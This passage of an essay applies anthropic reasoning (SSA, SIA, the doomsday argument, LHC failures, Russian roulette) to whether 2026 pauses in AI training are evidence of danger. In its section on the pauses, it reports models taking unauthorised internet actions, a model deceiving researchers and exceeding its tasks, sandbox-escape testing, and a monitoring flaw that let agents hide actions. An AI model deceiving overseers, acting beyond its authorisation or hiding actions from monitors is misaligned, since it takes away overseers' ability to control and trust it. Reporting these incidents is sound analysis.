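The timing condition no longer applies either, because the ratio would still be 3 to 1 if fast progress had not yet killed anyone, as long as developers could foresee the danger. Such a slowdown can therefore support the general claim that AI is dangerous as well as the narrower claim that we have just escaped extinction. But a period without a slowdown is weak evidence of safety, even before we consider whether anyone survived, because it has a probability of 0.7 if AI is dangerous and 0.9 if it is safe.

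### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the two companies best known for their frontier models stopped some of their work, citing danger among their reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It gave two reasons: a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

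If OpenAI follows its own rules, a model that can do more damage makes a slowdown more probable. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The rules then call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

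Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning over the summer after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that the company had said earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

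OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. That month it also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

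By December 2026 OpenAI was training and releasing models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects.

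Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and this latest delay was still in force. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic had also suspended the general release of new frontier models and begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

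These events are weak evidence for the danger hypothesis. The progress that OpenAI gave up in September arrived, at least in part, two months later with GPT-6.2, and it did not kill anyone. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.2 is a different model and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. But anyone who thinks the shelved release would have caused extinction needs to explain why a more advanced model in the same line did not.

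They are better evidence that advanced AI is hard to control, though people can easily count that evidence twice. In another invented example, an alarming incident has a probability of 0.6 if AI is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. Whether AI is dangerous or safe, the company pauses after half of such incidents and never pauses without one. A pause then has a probability of 0.3 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, the same figures as before. But the incident alone already favours danger by 3 to 1, and learning that the company also paused leaves that ratio unchanged. Someone who became more worried in July on hearing about Hugging Face should not become more worried again in August merely because OpenAI reacted.

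A pause adds evidence when it reveals something outsiders did not know. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra did, because the public learned how the model had behaved in private tests. Anthropic's delay of pretraining revealed less. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main aims were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) says that the company wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. A company would want to do that for any valuable model, even a harmless one.

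The delay also may not have been real. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. A LessWrong commenter wondered if Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. If companies sometimes announce pauses for reasons unrelated to danger, a pause is weaker evidence of danger. If such an announcement has a separate 20% chance under either hypothesis, the chance of hearing about a pause becomes 0.44 under danger and 0.28 under safety, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6.

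I doubt that the delay was invented. Anthropic had already disclosed it in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. That document also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, and concludes that Anthropic did move something.

It is less clear that the pauses produced a slowdown, in the sense of capabilities advancing less than forecast. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models in November. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra with the protections built for Astra, even though Terra meets the Critical threshold. In the essay announcing its August pause, OpenAI described frontier models' capabilities as "rapidly accelerating". The pauses show how danger can cause delay, but they are not an example of the two-year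 stall.

### Slowdowns with other causes

A real stall might come from a shortage of chips or electricity, or from research becoming harder, rather than from caution. How a stall bears on the danger hypothesis depends on its cause. The following figures are again invented, and we assume that only one cause operates at a time.

| Cause of the slowdown | Chance under danger | Chance under safety | Likelihood ratio |
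|---|---|---|---|
| Developers or governments react to signs of danger | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3:1 for danger |
| Shortage of chips or power | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1:1 |
| Research proves harder than expected | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4:1 for safety |
| Any of these | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2:1 for safety |

A shortage of chips or power is the closest to the original example. An earthquake that destroys a chip factory, or a long wait for a grid connection, is about as likely whether or not the next AI model would be dangerous. A war over Taiwan may not be entirely independent of that danger, however. Miller and Turchin mention the suggestion that American sanctions on Chinese AI make such a war more likely. If the US imposes sanctions partly because it fears what AI can do, then dangerous AI makes the war slightly more likely, and the resulting chip shortage is weak evidence of danger, even for an observer on Mars.

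Research difficulty is evidence against the danger hypothesis, which requires lethal AI to have been near. If the field was within two years of a system that could kill everyone, its methods were probably still working well. A stall caused by the methods themselves suggests that such a system was further away than people thought. It is much weaker evidence about whether that system would be dangerous once built.

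The bottom row is for someone who knows only that benchmark scores have flattened, not why. On these figures, an unexplained stall is slightly reassuring. Other figures could make it mild evidence of danger, so I would not put much weight on the 1.2. The direction of the update depends on how likely each cause was under each hypothesis, so the sensible response to a surprising stall is to find out what caused it.

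### Evidence of danger that lowers the risk

If developers slow down because they have seen signs of danger, we should think it more likely that AI is dangerous. The chance of catastrophe can still fall, because the slowdown gives people time to address the danger.

Go back to the example in which a slowdown has a chance of 0.3 under danger and 0.1 under safety. Fast progress in a dangerous world still leads to extinction with a chance of 0.9. After a slowdown, suppose that developers eventually build the dangerous system anyway, but that the extra safety work cuts the chance of extinction to 0.4. For simplicity, anyone who survives fast progress is safe afterwards. Before the two years begin, the chance of extinction is:

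0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 37.5%

After a slowdown, the danger hypothesis is 75% likely, and the chance of extinction is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. The slowdown should make people more convinced that AI is dangerous but less afraid that it will kill them.

This depends on developers using the extra time to reduce the risk. If they waste it and the chance of extinction in a dangerous world stays at 0.9, the estimated overall chance of extinction rises from 45% before the slowdown to 67.5% after it. In this case the slowdown did no harm, but it is evidence that the world is dangerous. With these numbers, the delay has to lower the 0.9 to about 0.52 before its benefit outweighs this bad news.

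Amodei's two essays make a similar point without the arithmetic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up, and adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. It also opposes a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

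Some evidence suggests that the companies used their pauses to work on safety. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. Anthropic moved staff to safety and monitoring and, by Amodei's account, dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Outsiders have confirmed less than the companies have reported. In a pilot review, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

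How much a few weeks can achieve depends on the danger. A few weeks is long enough to repair a leaky test environment or make a model's weights harder to steal. But Lifland doubts that the world is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. American companies do not have a lead that long over China, so Lifland expects such a slowdown to require international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland's estimate seems to me safer to plan around, since nobody has yet shown how to align such a system. On that view, a six-week delay barely changes the 0.9, and if signs of danger caused the delay, news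 of it should make people think catastrophe is more likely.

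## Does the answer depend on the theory of anthropic reasoning?

The calculations for the stall and the pauses treated survival like any other fact about the world. SSA and SIA might change the results, because both let the number of observers affect the odds, and extinction changes that number. If either theory favoured the selection story, defenders of that story could accept all the arithmetic so far but object that it ignores the number of observers.

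In a universe with only one inhabited world, neither theory supports the anthropic shadow. Jessica Taylor had assumed that SSA would support it, but found otherwise after working through an example in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*.

### The Cold War example

The example tests the popular claim that our surviving the Cold War is no evidence about nuclear risk, because even if humanity had died in 99% of possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in one where it survived.

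Taylor imagines a world whose nuclear risk is either high or low. A cold war would cause extinction with a probability of 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A cold war may or may not happen, so there are four types of world, all equally likely. Since a cold war can end in either survival or extinction, there are six possible histories. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

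| History | People who ever live | Starting probability under SSA | Starting probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 24.75% | 14.3% |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| High risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 1 billion | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 2 billion | 22.5% | 26.0% |
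| Low risk, no cold war | 2 billion | 25% | 28.9% |

The SSA column repeats the prior probabilities, because every history contains people. SIA halves the weight of the two histories that end in extinction, since they contain half as many people, and then rescales the column to 100%. The three high-risk rows add up to 50% under SSA but only 43.6% under SIA, because high-risk worlds are more likely to lose their second billion people.

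Now suppose you learn that you live after a cold war. Only the two rows with a cold war and survival are left. Half of the people in each of those histories live after the war, so learning that you are one of them does not change the ratio between the rows. Under SSA, the ratio of high risk to low risk is 0.25 to 22.5, or 1 to 90. The ratio is the same under SIA, because the rescaling affected both rows equally. Both theories therefore leave a 1.1% chance that the risk was high. If survival were uninformative, that chance would have stayed at 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA.

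In general, SSA and SIA disagree only when the worlds still possible after the observation have different populations. In this example, only extinction could change the population, and anyone alive after the war knows it didn't happen.

Restricting the reference class to people who live after the cold war makes no difference here. Under SSA, this excludes the worlds that died out, but their probability does not go specifically to the high-risk worlds that survived. The chances of a high-risk and a low-risk world with survivors are still 0.25% and 22.5%. Likewise, for the two-year stall in a single world, both theories leave the odds on danger at 1:1 if the population to date and in the future is the same whether AI is dangerous or safe.

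### The doomsday argument

However, it is strange to assume that the future population would be the same whether or not AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, fewer people will probably ever live, even if a stall in AI progress has kept everyone alive so far. So the worlds that are still possible have different populations, and the two theories give different answers.

Suppose that either 200 billion or 20 trillion humans will ever live, and that ordinary evidence makes the two equally likely. You know your approximate place in the order of births, which is within the first 200 billion. Under SSA, the chance of having that place is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 20 trillion if it is long. This favors the short future by 100 to 1, so you should be about 99% sure that humanity will end early. This is the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the long future starts out with 100 times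 the weight because it contains 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, and the odds stay at 1:1.

To see what this does to the evidence from a slowdown, suppose that ordinary evidence gives the short future only a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. Suppose also that a slowdown has a 10% chance if the future is short and a 20% chance if it is long. The calculation under SSA is:

odds on a short future after a slowdown = prior odds × (chance of a slowdown if the future is short / chance if it is long) × (people in the long future / people in the short future)

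| | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1:9 (10%) | 1:18 (5%) |
| SSA | 100:9 (92%) | 50:9 (85%) |

SSA gives a far more pessimistic estimate in both rows, but the slowdown halves the odds in each. The last factor in the formula is 100 whether the chance of a slowdown was 1% or 50%, and it would still be 100 if progress had been fast. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument therefore already had a reason to expect extinction before the slowdown, and the argument gives them no additional reason to interpret the slowdown as a narrow escape. This assumes that the slowdown does not change how many people will live in each future.

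Each theory has an implication that some philosophers reject. Neal considers the doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. SIA avoids that argument but leads to Bostrom's problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose that two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, and one predicts ten trillion intelligent species while the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will favour the first by a trillion to one, and will keep believing it after almost any experiment that seems to refute it, because the chance of fraud or error in the experiment is much higher than one in a trillion. Bostrom rejects SIA for this reason. Neal replies that SIA's answer looks right when the two theories differ only in how densely observers are spread, and that the example supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size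 of the universe.

Another approach is to not let the number of people affect ordinary estimates at all. *Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021) does this using a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that beliefs should match known chances, which we also used to extend the argument from Jacob to Jill. On this approach, someone in room 7 in the numbered rooms example should still give each world a probability of 50%.

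The drawback is that the same person must then have favoured the larger world by 10 to 1 before learning the room number. Thomas accepts this rather than leave everyday reasoning about chances "hostage" to a coin flip's effect on population size. It seems odd that an engineer would need to work out how many people will ever be born before estimating how often chip factories burn down.

### If many worlds exist

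The best way to rescue the anthropic shadow is to suppose that many worlds like ours really exist. Say there are 1,000, all with the same level of nuclear risk, and each goes through a cold war. If the risk is high, each has a 1% chance of survival. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%

Whether the risk is high or low, someone almost certainly survives somewhere. Survivors can only find themselves in a world that survived, so their survival seems to give them no information about the risk.

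If this is right, the selection story about AI works after all. In the earlier example of the stall, survivors were 5.3 times as likely to see a slowdown if AI was dangerous, but the lower chance of survival cancelled this out. With many worlds, the factor of 5.3 remains, because there are survivors somewhere whether or not AI is dangerous.

### Nuclear fine-tuning

One argument of this kind, the nuclear fine-tuning argument, is adapted from a debate about God. The constants of physics seem finely tuned to permit life, and some philosophers take this as evidence of a designer. A common reply is that there may be many universes with different constants, and living things can only find themselves in one that permits life. The nuclear argument is the same reply applied to the claim that our survival shows that deterrence works.

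The argument starts from four close calls with nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina. In 1962 officers on a Soviet submarine near Cuba considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov objected. In 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas and threw its warhead clear. In 1995 Russian commanders mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible attack. If each incident had an even chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all four times was about 6%. Such luck seems to need an explanation if there is only one world, but if there are many, some were bound to be lucky every time. Most people alive today would live in those worlds, because few people would be left in the others.

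In the usual version of the example, a nuclear war leaves 5% of the population. If half of all worlds had such a war, about 95% of the people now alive would live in worlds that did not. Even if 95% of worlds had one, 51% of people would still live in worlds with a peaceful record. According to this argument, a peaceful record is therefore weak evidence about whether deterrence is safe.

The effect is real if we count only people alive now. Compare the hypothesis that 95% of worlds have had a nuclear war with the hypothesis that 5% have. Taken at face value, peace in our world favours the second hypothesis by 19 to 1. But the share of people now alive who live in peaceful worlds is 51% under the first hypothesis and 99.7% under the second, so counting only them, peace favours the second by only about 2 to 1.

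Including past people in the reference class restores most of the missing evidence. Suppose that each world had 100 billion people in the past and has 8 billion now if there was no war. Then SSA favours the safer hypothesis by about 18 to 1, because a person drawn at random from all of history is much less likely to be living in a peaceful present if most worlds have been devastated. SIA favours it by exactly 19 to 1.

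The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a universe with the wrong constants never contains anyone, whereas a world that nuclear war destroys has already had billions of inhabitants. Someone who draws observers at random needs a reason to leave those people out.

Taylor reports another objection, from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If enough generations followed, most people in a high-risk world would live after its first nuclear war and would find traces of it. We find none, which should surprise even someone who believes that the risk is high and survivorship bias hides it.

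### Using all of one's evidence

The two ways to make survival uninformative are to count only people who are alive now and to describe the evidence too vaguely, as "someone survived somewhere". That description leaves out that survivors also know which world they are in, or at least a lot about it.

Neal uses a thought experiment to show why this matters. You are in a group of volunteers whose size is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each volunteer sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. You had a 1 in 8 chance of this sequence however many others took part, so your tosses are no evidence about the size of the group. If you knew only that some volunteer got this sequence, that would favour a larger group, because more people would have had a chance to get it. The fact that the experimenters recruited you also favours a larger group,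 whatever you tossed.

Neal's remedy is full non-indexical conditioning. You ask how probable it is that someone with exactly your memories exists, including the trivial ones, without using the fact that this person is you. In the experiment, each additional volunteer adds the same tiny chance of a match, so a group of 20 is twenty times as likely to include someone with your memories as a group of one. Counting your own recruitment as evidence gives the same answer.

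The same method works for the 1,000 worlds. About 10 survive if nuclear risk is high, and about 900 survive if it is low. A survivor with exactly your memories is therefore 90 times as likely to exist if the risk is low, the same ratio as in Taylor's single world.

| How a survivor among the 1,000 worlds reasons | Likelihood ratio for low risk |
|---|---|
| "Someone survived somewhere" | 1:1 |
| SSA, counting only people after the cold war | 1:1 |
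| SSA, counting equal numbers before and after | 48:1 |
| SIA | 90:1 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | 90:1 |

The 48 is lower than 90 because SSA again applies a small doomsday penalty to the low-risk universe, which has more people in total. For the stall, SIA and full non-indexical conditioning both give 1 to 1, since 100 worlds have a slowdown and survivors whether AI is dangerous or safe. SSA gives 5.3 to 1 for danger if we count only people alive now. If we also count the people of the previous century, assuming a constant population, the ratio falls to about 1.02 to 1.

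So the selection story works if many worlds exist, SSA applies only to people alive now, and AI is equally dangerous in every world. If half of the 1,000 worlds in the nuclear example had high risk and half had low risk, about 5 high-risk worlds and 450 low-risk worlds would survive. A survivor should then favour low risk by 90 to 1, even if SSA counts only people alive now. Equal danger is a fair assumption for AI, because whether a given system could kill everyone depends more on the technology than on local history, but limiting the reference class to people alive now is much harder to defend.

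Neal offers a test that this choice fails. People who have the same information and discuss it fully should reach the same conclusion about the facts. Suppose each of the 1,000 worlds has a Martian colony that is never at risk and has as many people as Earth, and every survivor on Earth has a partner there. A Martian who counts only Martians has a 1% chance of having a living partner under high risk and a 90% chance under low risk, so finding that their partner is alive leads them to favour low risk by 90 to 1. The partner on Earth, who counts only survivors on Earth, stays at 1 to 1. Neither can tell the other anything new about the risk, and they would still disagree after years of discussion. If both count everyone on both planets, both favour low risk by 48 to 1.

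Discarding the details of one's own world would also make it impossible to learn from experiments. In a large enough universe, someone has made every possible mistaken measurement, so an astronomer who knew only that someone had obtained a certain reading could conclude nothing from it. Scientists can use the reading because they know more, including who took it and with what instrument. A person who uses such details in the laboratory cannot consistently ignore them when thinking about nuclear war or AI.

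When Neal applies full non-indexical conditioning to these puzzles, he sets aside universes so large that they probably contain several people with exactly the same memories. In an infinite universe, or if every possible quantum outcome happens in some branch (the starting point for quantum immortality), someone with your memories would exist however dangerous the Cold War was. The ratio would fall to 1:1, as it would for almost every other question. To learn anything in such a universe, we need to consider how common different observations are, not just whether they occur. The difference between 10 surviving worlds in 1,000 and 900 in 1,000 then matters again.

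### Do observers need a theory of their own?

Burock questions whether we should choose among these theories at all. In one well-known example, three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 people receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you are in, it seems sensible to bet on the later one. Burock points out that the same reasoning applies to a green ball that came from either a group of three or a group of 5,000. Such puzzles are hard because you aren't told how the ball reached you, which has nothing to do with observers.

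Burock thinks that the presumptuous philosopher confuses two cases. Suppose that a forest contains a single pack, equally likely to have 5 wolves or 10, and a guide who was certain to show you a wolf does so. You learn nothing about the pack's size. If the forest instead contains one pack of 5 and one of 10, and you see a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack. Burock thinks the philosopher is in the first case, because only one of the two universes exists and it would have contained observers either way. The philosopher should therefore not favour the universe with more observers.

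Burock also objects to the idea of a reference class. If observers are physical systems, scientists can count them, but they could just as well count ants or robots. If private experience is what matters, physical theories do not assign it a probability, and nobody can identify the same experience in two people to count it twice. This objection seems stronger against SSA and SIA as general methods than against the calculations about the stall, which need only the probability that people are still alive and that progress has slowed.

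Burock holds that "I observe myself" cannot help us choose between theories, because any universe we consider must already be compatible with our existence. Survival can still be evidence, though a defender of the anthropic shadow might take Burock's point to mean that it never is. The wolves example depends on whether the guide was certain to show you a wolf, and nothing made it certain that the people of 1945 would have descendants in 2026. Nothing would have guaranteed that the people who forecast rapid AI progress would live to see a stall, either. They existed before the two years began, and could have written down how likely they were to survive if AI was dangerous, and how likely if it was safe.

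## How many lucky breaks would it take to suspect more than luck?

A lucky break is an improbable event that prevents or delays a possible catastrophe. A single slowdown in AI progress is no evidence of danger if it was equally probable whether or not AI was dangerous. People find this harder to accept after a tenth improbable delay, when it seems unreasonable to keep attributing the delays to chance. The argument about how many lucky breaks should make us suspect more than luck began after a machine had broken down once.

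### The Large Hadron Collider

In September 2008, a fault stopped the collider little more than a week after it started running. Banerjee's *The post LHC universe?* describes an explosion of helium followed by a postponement until spring. Some people had feared that the collisions would create a small black hole. After the breakdown, people online suggested half-seriously that the collider might have worked in most worlds, and that only the worlds where it failed still had anyone in them to read the news. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already suggested in 1988 that if something stopped an accelerator every time its operators tried to start it, the machine might be destroying the worlds in which it ran.

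Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures before people should consider an anthropic explanation. He adapted the question from an exercise by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The number of heads in a row it would take to convince you that a coin is fixed shows how improbable you thought a fixed coin was to begin with. Two heads shouldn't convince anyone who wasn't already suspicious, but a hundred should be more than enough to convince anyone.

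Yudkowsky also remarked that the anthropic explanation was premature. The collider broke before it was due to produce any collisions, so everyone would still have been alive that week if it had worked perfectly. The explanation would begin to apply a few weeks later, and he wondered how people could foresee changing their minds without being able to do so at once. They can't, because today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Between the breakdown and the planned date of the first collisions, people would learn only that they were still alive, which they already expected because a broken collider could not kill them.

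Z. M. Davis, one of Yudkowsky's readers, calculated that thirteen failures could make a deadly collider slightly more likely than not. The calculation starts with odds of one to a billion that the collider would destroy the world, and assumes that a harmless one, being a delicate machine, has a 1 in 5 chance of failing at each attempt. If the collider is deadly, survivors always see a failure, so Davis multiplied the odds by five for each failure, or by about 1.2 billion for thirteen.

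Two other readers, simon and Benya Fallenstein, found the flaw. The machine has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking whether or not it would have been deadly, so the correct factor is 1, and it is still 1 after thirteen failures. Davis's mistake also makes a single slowdown look suspicious. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that simon and Fallenstein had persuaded him. Yudkowsky held out longer. He explained that he was using SSA without SIA, which he knew was wrong, because he had no better approach.

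In Practical Ethics' *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*, Sandberg also calculated that 30 failures in a row, all for unrelated reasons, would make it more than 50% likely that something stranger than faulty hardware was at work. At the time he put the chance of this at about 2 in a billion. Both figures fit prior odds of one in a billion that double with every failure, since thirty doublings give a factor of about 1.07 billion. But the odds should double only if the alternative to bad luck makes a failure more probable, and the hypothesis that the collider is deadly doesn't do that by itself. The long run of failures never happened. The collider restarted in November 2009 and has operated for years since.

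### The deadly coin

In 2023, LessWrong contributor Christopher King proposed a test for disputes like this one that does not require a theory of observers. A coin has "zero" on one side and "one" on the other, and it is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero. Before each flip, the player states a probability p that it will land one. A friend then receives 1000 × (1 − (p − x)²) points, where x is the number that comes up, so more accurate forecasts earn more. If the coin lands one, the player dies and the game ends, but the friend keeps the points.

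Suppose the coin has landed on zero seven times. According to the shadow argument, the player has learned nothing, because nobody alive could have seen anything else. The coin is still 50% likely to be fair, so the chance that the next flip lands on one is 1/4.

Ordinary updating gives a very different answer. In 256 games, 128 will have a coin that always lands zero, and all of these reach the eighth flip. The other 128 have a fair coin, and on average only one of them gets that far. That leaves 129 games, one of which has a fair coin, so the chance of a one on the next flip is half of 1/129, or 1/258.

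King asks which rule the player would choose before the game, knowing that the friend's points depend on it. The average contribution of the eighth flip is

1000 × [½ (1 − p²) + (1/256) (1 − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²)]

The first term covers the coin that always lands zero, and the second covers the fair coin, weighted by the chance that it gives seven zeros. The sum is highest when p is 1/258. A player who plans to say 1/4 gives up about 30 points on that flip alone. The plan was made for the case where the player survives seven flips, so surviving them is no reason to abandon it. King therefore calls the anthropic shadow reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who reason that way would, on reflection, decide in advance to stop.

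The same argument works for goals other than accurate forecasts. Imagine that a player who dies becomes a ghost whose only option is to do nothing. The ghost doesn't affect the world, and we can assign its existence the same value as the player's death. The best plan for the game with ghosts is therefore also the best plan for the real game. In the game with ghosts, nobody stops being a player, so there is no missing observer to correct for.

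*Non-poisonous cake* describes a case where you learn of the danger only afterwards. You toss a coin that may be biased, cover it, eat a cake, and then see that the coin landed tails. This makes a bias towards tails more likely. Someone then tells you that the cake would have been poisoned if the coin had landed heads. It would be odd to reverse your update about the coin because of this.

Seven zeros are more probable if King's coin can't land on one, so the player's survival is reassuring, whereas the collider's failures are equally probable whether it is deadly or harmless. Vladimir Nesov describes a game with the collider's structure in *No Anthropic Evidence*. A hidden coin toss decides whether a gun is loaded. The player then tosses a second coin as many times as they like. Heads does nothing. Tails fires the gun, and the player goes free if it is empty. Anyone who quits early faces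 a 75% chance of being shot.

After 1,000 heads, the gun is still 50% likely to be loaded, because 1,000 heads are exactly as improbable with an empty gun as with a loaded one. Playing on is safer than quitting, though the player may be tempted to quit on the grounds that a loaded gun would explain why they have seen only heads.

### Anthropic angels

One of Nesov's readers pointed out that nobody who tossed 1,000 heads would still believe the coin was fair. It would be sensible to suspect that something makes it land heads. King uses "anthropic angel" for any hypothesis that something systematically protects observers from death. The protection might come from an unknown law of nature, a simulator who rewinds fatal outcomes, or a well-meaning saboteur. King also counts quantum immortality as one, the idea that we always find ourselves in a branch of reality where we survive.

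Suppose the prior odds that a perfect protector exists are one to a million, and that each break was needed to prevent a catastrophe and had a 1 in 10 chance by luck alone. A perfect protector would make each break certain, so each one multiplies the odds by ten.

| Independent breaks so far | Odds of a protector against luck | Chance of another break when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1,000,000 | 10% |
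| 3 | 1:1,000 | 10.1% |
| 6 | 1:1 | 55% |
| 9 | 1,000:1 | 99.9% |

After six lucky breaks, the odds are even, and a person should think another escape more likely than not. The shadow argument implies instead that they should grow more afraid with each break. Yudkowsky had asked whether, after 100 failures of the collider, people should keep it ready and fire it only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism, so that only worlds without the disaster would remain. One reader replied that after 100 failures they would expect the next attempt to fail too.

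This reasoning doesn't depend on death. King imagines a forgetful person who keeps nearly losing a favourite fedora, but odd coincidences save it each time. After enough of them, the owner should suspect that something is looking after the hat. It would be strange to conclude that the hat is in terrible danger merely because someone wearing it can't observe that it is lost.

King goes further and holds that collider failures could never be evidence that the collider is dangerous. This is too strong if the protector acts only against real dangers. Suppose AI is 50% likely to be lethal, the prior odds that a protector exists are one to a million, and it would interfere only if AI is lethal. After six breaks, three explanations are equally probable: lethal AI with a protector, lethal AI with luck, and harmless AI with luck. The probability that AI is lethal has risen from 50% to 67%. Yet the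 chance that the next attempt kills everyone has fallen from 45% to 30%, because in one of the three cases the protector will interfere again. An observer on Mars would reach the same figures, so this doesn't support the shadow argument.

Relying on apparent protection can still seem reckless. *Learning Russian Roulette* describes someone who remembers surviving many rounds with one bullet in six chambers, while about a sixth of other people's rounds ended in death. Each round survived favours the hypothesis "I cannot die this way" over ordinary luck by 6 to 5. After enough rounds, standard theories recommend accepting a dollar to play again, though this seems obviously wrong.

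Playing another round of Russian roulette for a dollar becomes reasonable much later than one might think. If the prior odds that a player is protected are one to a million, it takes 76 surviving rounds to reach even odds. The chance of dying in the next round is then 1 in 12, which is far too high a risk to take for a dollar. A player who would pay a dollar to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of death should refuse until they have survived 155 rounds. Only about one unprotected player in two trillion would survive that long, and anyone who does should first check whether the revolver works.

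### Ordinary protectors, shared causes and hindsight

Some ordinary explanations, such as a faulty revolver, start out much more probable than an angel. Another of Yudkowsky's readers thought a secret group was more likely to sabotage the collider than the collider was to destroy the world, and so would suspect sabotage first. Similarly, a long run of nuclear close calls might mean that officers are more reluctant to launch than we assumed.

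Suppose an ordinary protector of this kind has prior odds of one to a hundred against luck and makes each break 50% likely. Each break then multiplies those odds by five. After six breaks, the ordinary protector is about 156 times as probable as luck, while the perfect angel is only as probable as luck. The angel would overtake the ordinary protector after 14 breaks, but a good investigator would have found the saboteur by then.

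The breaks must also be independent, which is why Sandberg specified unrelated failures. If one pandemic closes factories, delays shipping and keeps researchers at home, those are not three separate pieces of luck. Suppose the first of six breaks had a 1 in 10 chance, and each of the others had an even chance once the first had happened. The chance of all six was then 1 in 320, compared with 1 in a million for six independent breaks at 1 in 10 each. Someone who started with odds of 1 to a million that a perfect protector exists should now put them at about 1 to 3,100.

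Hindsight weakens the evidence further. Imagine 60 different events that could have slowed AI over some period, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance. There is a 56% chance that at least six of them happen by luck alone. If six happen, anyone who lists only those and multiplies their chances together will get a misleading figure of one in a million, because the calculation leaves out the 54 that could have happened and didn't. Almost anything can go on such a list. For example, one reader of a post about disasters wondered whether people who could have hastened advanced AI would turn out to have died early.

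Naming the break in advance avoids this. The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed that influences from the future might be stopping the collider from producing Higgs particles, and suggested a test. In a version quoted on Yudkowsky's page, the laboratory would draw one card from a deck of 100 million hearts and a single spade, and would limit or cancel the experiment if it drew the spade. Drawing the spade would have been real evidence of interference, because nobody could have picked it out afterwards from a long list of oddities. The test would also have worked without endangering anyone's life.

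### Knowledge that only survivors can use

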